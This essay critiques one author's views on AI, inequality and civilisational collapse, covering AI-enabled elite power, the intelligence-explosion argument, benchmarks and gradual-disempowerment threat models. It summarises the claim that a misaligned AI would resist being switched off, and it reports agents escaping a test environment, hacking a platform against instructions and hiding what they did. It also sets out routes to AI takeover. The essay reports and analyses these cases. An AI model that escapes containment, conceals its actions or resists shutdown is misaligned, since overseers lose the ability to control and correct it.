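The most serious objection to Ahmed's argument about the underclass is that AI might make extreme inequality more durable. Very unequal societies, such as feudal Europe, have lasted for centuries, even though their rulers needed ordinary people to grow food and fight, which gave those people some power. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd, ordered to fire on crowds, joined them instead. A government that used machines as workers and soldiers would not face that danger.

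The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) develops the same thought in detail in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He examines the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, could break up the existing political order. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He begins with the view of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that European elites gave up wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries because they feared unrest. Employers also needed healthy, educated workers. If AI and robots replace those workers, elites have little reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income, and strikes no longer hurt them.

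AI could also make protest harder. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that these purchases reduced it. He imagines wealthy families eventually leaving the market. A family that owns a car factory could convert it to make robots, and use them to grow its food and run its household. The state would then have nothing to tax, because there would be no sales or wages.

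Carvalho also describes how AI might concentrate the economy. Governments competing with China would exempt AI companies from ordinary rules and protect them from competition, and the companies would then buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. He concedes that cheap AI, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, would weaken this part of the argument. The breakdown of democratic institutions doesn't depend on this concentration, because elites would stop needing workers no matter how many companies sold AI.

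Ahmed and Carvalho therefore agree about much of the danger but disagree about the outcome. Ahmed expects the unequal order to break down. In Carvalho's worst case, democratic government and most of humanity disappear, but a tiny elite served by machines survives. Whether that counts as the collapse of civilisation depends partly on the definition, but their disagreement matters for anyone hoping that an unjust order would bring itself down. Researchers who study gradual disempowerment are also concerned that people could lose their influence without any sudden breakdown.

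Carvalho's essay does describe one mechanism that could make such an order fragile. As AI gets better at a task, fewer young people have a reason to learn it. Students who read that an AI program beats 85% of human coders may not bother learning to code, so the program could beat a larger share of the next generation without improving. Young people also learn from those around them, so the loss of skill could spread. Such a society would have few people able to take over if its machines failed. The evidence for a decline on this scale is thin, and Carvalho's comparisons (with the end of the Western Roman Empire and with colonised peoples) involve conquest and the destruction of institutions as well as new technology.

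If AI eliminates office jobs long before robots can replace police and soldiers, there will be years when many people are unemployed and their rulers still depend on humans to control them. Conflict is most likely to bring about change during those years. Early signs of disruption in office work make this sequence plausible, but they don't show that mass unemployment is coming.

### Ahmed's later remarks on state power

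Ahmed's later comments on AI and the state do little to answer the objection. In *When Systems Crack*, a bulletin on the events of late July 2025, he describes China's Global AI Governance Action Plan as an attempt to write "the rules of the next world-system". He contrasts China's state-coordinated approach with Silicon Valley's reliance on the market, and says that information systems are becoming places where states project power. He notes that Google and Microsoft had signed the code of practice linked to the European Union's AI Act, and takes this as a sign that European rules are influencing companies worldwide.

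Ahmed counts the Chinese and European rules among the first signs of a new system. He doesn't discuss how a government that wrote such rules might use AI against its own citizens, which is odd given his 2023 warnings about centralised control.

The titles and summaries of Ahmed's essays on the 2026 Iran war are about oil, empire and war, and don't mention AI. The summary of *The Coming Collapse of Fascism*, from the same period, bears indirectly on the objection. It predicts that systemic crises will rapidly undo far-right projects in the United States, Russia and Israel over the next decade. This fits the loop in his theory in which governments use force and don't address the causes of disruption. But these regimes rely on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so even if he is right about them, that wouldn't establish what would happen to a government that no longer relies on people in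 these roles.

### Electricity

In the 2024 draft, Ahmed claims that AI can sustain its rapid progress only with a surplus of clean electricity. This follows from his view that the energy return on fossil fuels is falling. He hardly mentioned the subject in 2023, when he was more interested in how AI could forecast supply and demand on a grid powered by solar, wind and batteries. He expected a well-designed clean system to generate at least three times as much energy as the world used then.

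The International Energy Agency gave figures for the electricity AI needs in *Energy and AI* (2025). Data centres, which also do a great deal of other computing, used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expected this to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3%. That is growth of

(945 ÷ 415)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 15% a year

which is very fast, but from a small base. It expected renewables to meet nearly half of the additional demand, and coal and gas together more than 40%.

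These figures count against a strict reading of Ahmed's claim. AI has advanced rapidly on a mix of clean and fossil power, and the agency expected that mix to continue until at least 2030. Clean electricity may become essential later if fossil fuels decline as he expects. Even then, AI's demand, at 3% of the world's electricity, is too small to bring down industrial civilisation on its own.

The strain could still be severe in particular places, because companies build data centres close together and want power sooner than utilities can provide it. In the United States, the agency expected data centres to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand up to 2030. Politics can also hold back the supply of clean power. In July 2025 the US government cancelled 3.5 million acres of designated offshore wind areas. Ahmed's bulletin wrongly attributes this decision to the Biden administration,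 which had left office in January. AI companies can protect themselves from shortages more easily than households. Carvalho notes that Amazon bought a nuclear-powered data centre for $650 million.

An energy shortage would also slow AI, and with it the automation and surveillance that Ahmed fears. The energy argument may therefore be most useful as a reply to the objection that an unequal order could last. Rulers who had replaced their workers and police with machines would need constant electricity and new chips, and according to Carvalho's figures, one company in Taiwan makes 92% of the world's advanced processors.

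## Superintelligence and the mainstream arguments about AI risk

Rulers who replaced people with machines would also need the machines to obey them. Ahmed sees little danger of disobedience. He argued in 2023 that AI is not on course to match human intelligence, let alone escape human control. Much of the research on catastrophic AI risk takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously.

### The argument Ahmed rejects

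The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the central idea in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument usually runs as follows:

1. Developers build AGI.
2. AGI can do AI research, so it designs a better system, which designs a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" produces superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks.
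3. The superintelligence pursues goals its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Developers can reward only behaviour that looks right to them, and a system may learn some other goal that happens to produce that behaviour during training.
4. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

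Ahmed mainly discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of this argument. Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected a "singularity", an irreversible transformation of human life by AI, around 2045. He is an optimist, and both his forecast and Ahmed's objections are about the first two steps. Ahmed hardly discusses why an AI system might have the wrong goals.

He also treats the lack of evidence that chatbots are sentient as a reason to doubt that AGI is coming. The standard argument doesn't require sentience, since a system can plan and act effectively whether or not it experiences anything. Ahmed quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks that explaining everything a mind does may leave its experience unexplained. If so, doubting that machines are conscious is no reason to doubt what they can do.

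### Diminishing returns

Ahmed's first objection was that the technology behind chatbots was "already peaking". He cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model's training cost and Sam Altman's remark in April 2023 that the era of giant models was ending. He added that this was why OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation.

The GPT-4 report does contain diminishing returns of a kind. OpenAI fitted the model's error in predicting text to a curve of the form

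L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing used in training, b is negative and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. If b were −0.05, ten times the computing would remove only about 11% of the error above c. But the curve never reaches a peak, and a small fall in prediction error can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

Altman had also said that OpenAI would make its models "better in other ways", and from 2024 it released reasoning models such as o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. These had a big impact inside AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, and by January 2025 Altman was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

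Smaller developers also found other ways to improve. In the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. All the winning programs can run offline.

Ahmed may have been right about the limits of the original method, large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, argued in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that it "has plateaued on true generalization". But Ahmed wrongly predicted that progress would be merely incremental, because he treated the limits of one method as limits on what the field could soon achieve.

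### Induction and abduction

The second objection comes from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a machine learning engineer. Larson distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must follow from given premises, and induction generalises from observed cases. Abduction proposes a hypothesis to explain what someone has observed. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described its form roughly like this:

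- We observe a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be unsurprising.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Abduction can explain what we observe by something nobody can see, as gravity explains falling apples. Larson argues that machine learning is induction, however much data it uses, and that nobody has a theory of abduction that could be used to build it into a machine. Ahmed concludes that chatbots cannot by themselves produce "fundamentally new knowledge or understanding".

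This argument assumes that a system trained by induction can do nothing else. But induction describes how training adjusts a network, which doesn't settle what the trained network can do. The argument also assumes that engineers must understand an ability before they can produce it, yet evolution produced abductive reasoning in humans without any theory of it.

A reasonable test of abduction in a machine is whether, when it meets something unfamiliar, it can propose a hidden rule or cause, check it, and drop it if it fails. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented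 its own shorthand for planning moves. In one game it recorded the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and worked out which control did what. Inferring such rules from the results of a few moves is abduction, at least in a modest sense.

Mathematics provides a harder test. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of several results that Bauschard describes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the points where the function equals zero, apart from a simple, known set, all lie on a single line. Computers had already checked more than 12 trillion of these zeros without finding an exception, which is overwhelming inductive evidence but doesn't prove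 that the rest lie on the line.

A proof consists of deductions, but somebody has to find them. This usually means guessing that some intermediate statement is true because the theorem would follow from it, then trying to prove the statement and abandoning it if that fails. Such guesses are very close to Peirce's pattern. A mathematician worked with Claude, so we can't tell from the proof alone which of them made the crucial guesses. Astra had no human partner in the games.

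Bauschard also mentions a historian who used Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808 in 22 minutes. Here the artist's identity is the hypothesis and the drawings are the facts to explain.

Together, these cases make it very hard to defend Larson's claim that machine learning cannot do abduction. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, calls Astra impressive but says nobody knows how robust its ability to build such models is, and he expects it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complains that scientists know little about how it works. Larson was therefore right that a theory was missing. The lack of a theory is now a reason for caution, because developers who don't understand an ability can't easily predict when it will fail or how a system will use it.

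### Tools, culture and runaway improvement

For his third objection, Ahmed draws on an earlier essay by Chollet, who argued that human intelligence lies mostly in language, tools and institutions, and that a child raised without these does not develop it. Chollet argued that improving the brain alone would achieve as little as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the other machines. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for centuries without causing a runaway increase in intelligence, so he saw no reason why better AI should cause one.

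Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, makes the conveyor-belt comparison exact. If AI does a share p of research work s times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did half the work instantly, research would only double in speed. At 90%, research would be ten times faster, and at 99%, a hundred times. Chollet's point is therefore strong while people still have to do much of the work, but it weakens as their share shrinks.

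The ARC-AGI-3 results support part of Chollet's argument. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, in which it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to this software. Astra's intelligence evidently depended on its tools, as Chollet would expect. But a better tool greatly improved its score without any slow change in culture, and AI systems absorb much of human culture from their training data. Developers can also run thousands of copies of a system with the same tools. Even if intelligence is located in civilisation, it could still improve rapidly if AI can take over much of what civilisation does.

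Chollet now describes a path to AGI. He thinks scaling alone has reached its limits and expects progress from systems that adapt to new problems and develop solutions as programmers do, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. So Ahmed can no longer cite him for the view that AGI is "a fantasy". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition involves no theory of the brain or consciousness. A near-perfect score doesn't show that Astra meets the definition, because the games cover only some of the skills that people can learn.

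Whether a runaway will happen is disputed. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, as Stan reports in *The window for action may close* (2026). The same month, the futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he also argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Ahmed could be right that there will be no explosion, but slower progress could also lead to superintelligence, and the third and fourth steps of the standard argument would then still apply.

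### What the rejection leaves out

Ahmed's claims about power and inequality do not depend on any of these objections. They require that AI replace workers and influence beliefs, and that a small group control it. AGI would replace workers and influence beliefs more effectively than the chatbots of 2023, and it would threaten the complex jobs that Ahmed later considered safe. Carvalho shares Ahmed's complaint that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed political and economic risks, but he bases his own warning on the arrival of AGI. Ahmed could have done the same and kept nearly all of his argument.

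Ahmed would have had to add loss of control, because in his 2023 essays the danger comes from the people and institutions that use AI, and never from an AI system acting against its owners' wishes. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes an incident of that kind. A large group of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment, reached the internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had escaped containment during tests.

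For these companies, loss of control was a practical problem in systems they had already built. The incidents were far less serious than a takeover of society, but they are evidence that AI can behave in unintended ways without being superintelligent.

### Slower routes to catastrophe

Some researchers worry about catastrophes that require no sudden takeover, and their arguments are closer to Ahmed's. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Like Carvalho, they think institutions will have less reason to serve people whose work they no longer need, and they stress that this can happen without anyone intending it. Ahmed expects elites to gain power, but Kulveit and colleagues think elites could eventually lose it too, because competition would push them to leave more and more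 decisions to AI.

In a 2025 paper, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by superintelligence. An accumulative risk grows as smaller harms weaken a society, until a shock the society would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. The accumulative kind resembles Ahmed's picture of a civilisation that has become brittle, although Ahmed thinks civilisation was already breaking down for other reasons before modern AI arrived.

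The Oxford philosopher Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could combine. He assumes at the outset that power stays divided among many humans and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions. He then argues that AI could cause several harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth, and that these could interact to form a polycrisis. His main reason is that some of them weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest:

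- Inequality creates a group of people who want elite positions but can't get them, and who may try to overthrow the existing elite with popular support.
- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as Covid did in Britain.
- Wealthy people can protect themselves from many harms and so have less reason to address them.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

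The first of these offers an account of how conflict might begin, which Ahmed's argument about the underclass lacks. It also suggests that disappointed graduates could matter more than displaced manual workers, which would make early job losses in offices politically important. But Bales deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse, and claims only that his scenario is plausible enough to investigate. He also leaves out AI's effects on the climate, whereas ecological and energy crises are central to Ahmed's theory.

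Bales sees three ways the combined harms could end in existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extreme concentration of power could become permanent, society could hand most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests, or AI could seize control. He argues that the first two make the third easier. Powerful people would give their AI systems great authority from the start, so the systems would need less ability to take over, and a weakened society would be slower to notice and stop them. If Bales is right, the danger Ahmed emphasises increases the risk of the AI takeover he dismisses. Bales does not cite Ahmed, and the similarity of their arguments is not evidence of influence.

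| Argument | Main cause | Who is responsible | Feared outcome | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahmed | AI in a centralised order | Governments, companies, elites | Underclass and possible collapse | New institutions, wider ownership |
| Misalignment | AI with unintended goals | AI developers | Extinction or loss of control | Alignment research, pauses, regulation |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people by AI | Many competing institutions | Lasting loss of human influence | Protecting human influence |
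| Kasirzadeh | Accumulating AI harms | Many developers and users | Irreversible collapse | Tackling social and existential risks together |
| Bales | Interacting AI harms | Many developers and users | Tyranny, loss of control or takeover | Limiting concentrated power, keeping society able to respond |

### Present and future harms

Ahmed calls the expectation of AGI an "industry mythology", which puts him close to critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that such talk helps companies avoid addressing known harms. She finds it suspicious that chief executives issued new warnings just as opposition to data centres was growing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru takes a similar view in the interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Its summary contrasts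 liability under existing laws with the companies' "ploy for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to control the rules that govern it.

But a warning that suits a company can still be true. Phillips points out that many of the people raising the alarm are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Futrelle (2026) concludes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, that people should be afraid and regulate aggressively. These replies are persuasive against anyone who treats the companies' motives as proof that the danger is invented. They don't answer Lennard's complaint about neglected harms, which she makes without taking a position on what the executives believe.

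Ahmed is an awkward ally for some of these critics. Phillips discusses "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), make this criticism of talk about existential risk and regard AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. Ahmed is open to the same charge because he expects AI to transform every major industry and thinks it may contribute to the collapse of civilisation.

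People who worry about collapse can also take AGI seriously. Bendell has long predicted societal collapse, and in *After the Alarm* he considers AGI with poorly aligned goals a real concern. He regards the power and accountability of AI companies as key to reducing that risk, which is close to Ahmed's political position.

### Whether the remedies overlap

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. If those people want to monitor protesters or replace their workforce, a well-aligned system will help them do it. Successful alignment could therefore worsen the danger Ahmed describes by giving elites AI systems they can trust.

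Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime. The bill could delay further automation, but it would not change who owns existing AI systems, and companies could still use them to cut jobs or manipulate opinion. Enforcing it would also give the centralised state, which Ahmed distrusts, more control over computing and research. Regulation could help with his concerns if it included competition law, limits on surveillance and liability for harm as well as safety tests.

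Wider ownership would not solve misalignment by itself. If a cooperative trained a model with OpenAI's methods, the model could end up with the same unintended goals, and a pause would be harder to enforce with many independent developers. But spreading power more widely could still reduce the danger by giving more people the means to object when a company takes risks. Bales suggests that limiting the concentration of power may deserve particular effort, because concentrated power plays a part in all three of his routes to catastrophe. One way to address both misalignment and concentrated power is to prevent any company or government from giving an AI system control over weapons, police or essential infrastructure unless independent people can stop it.
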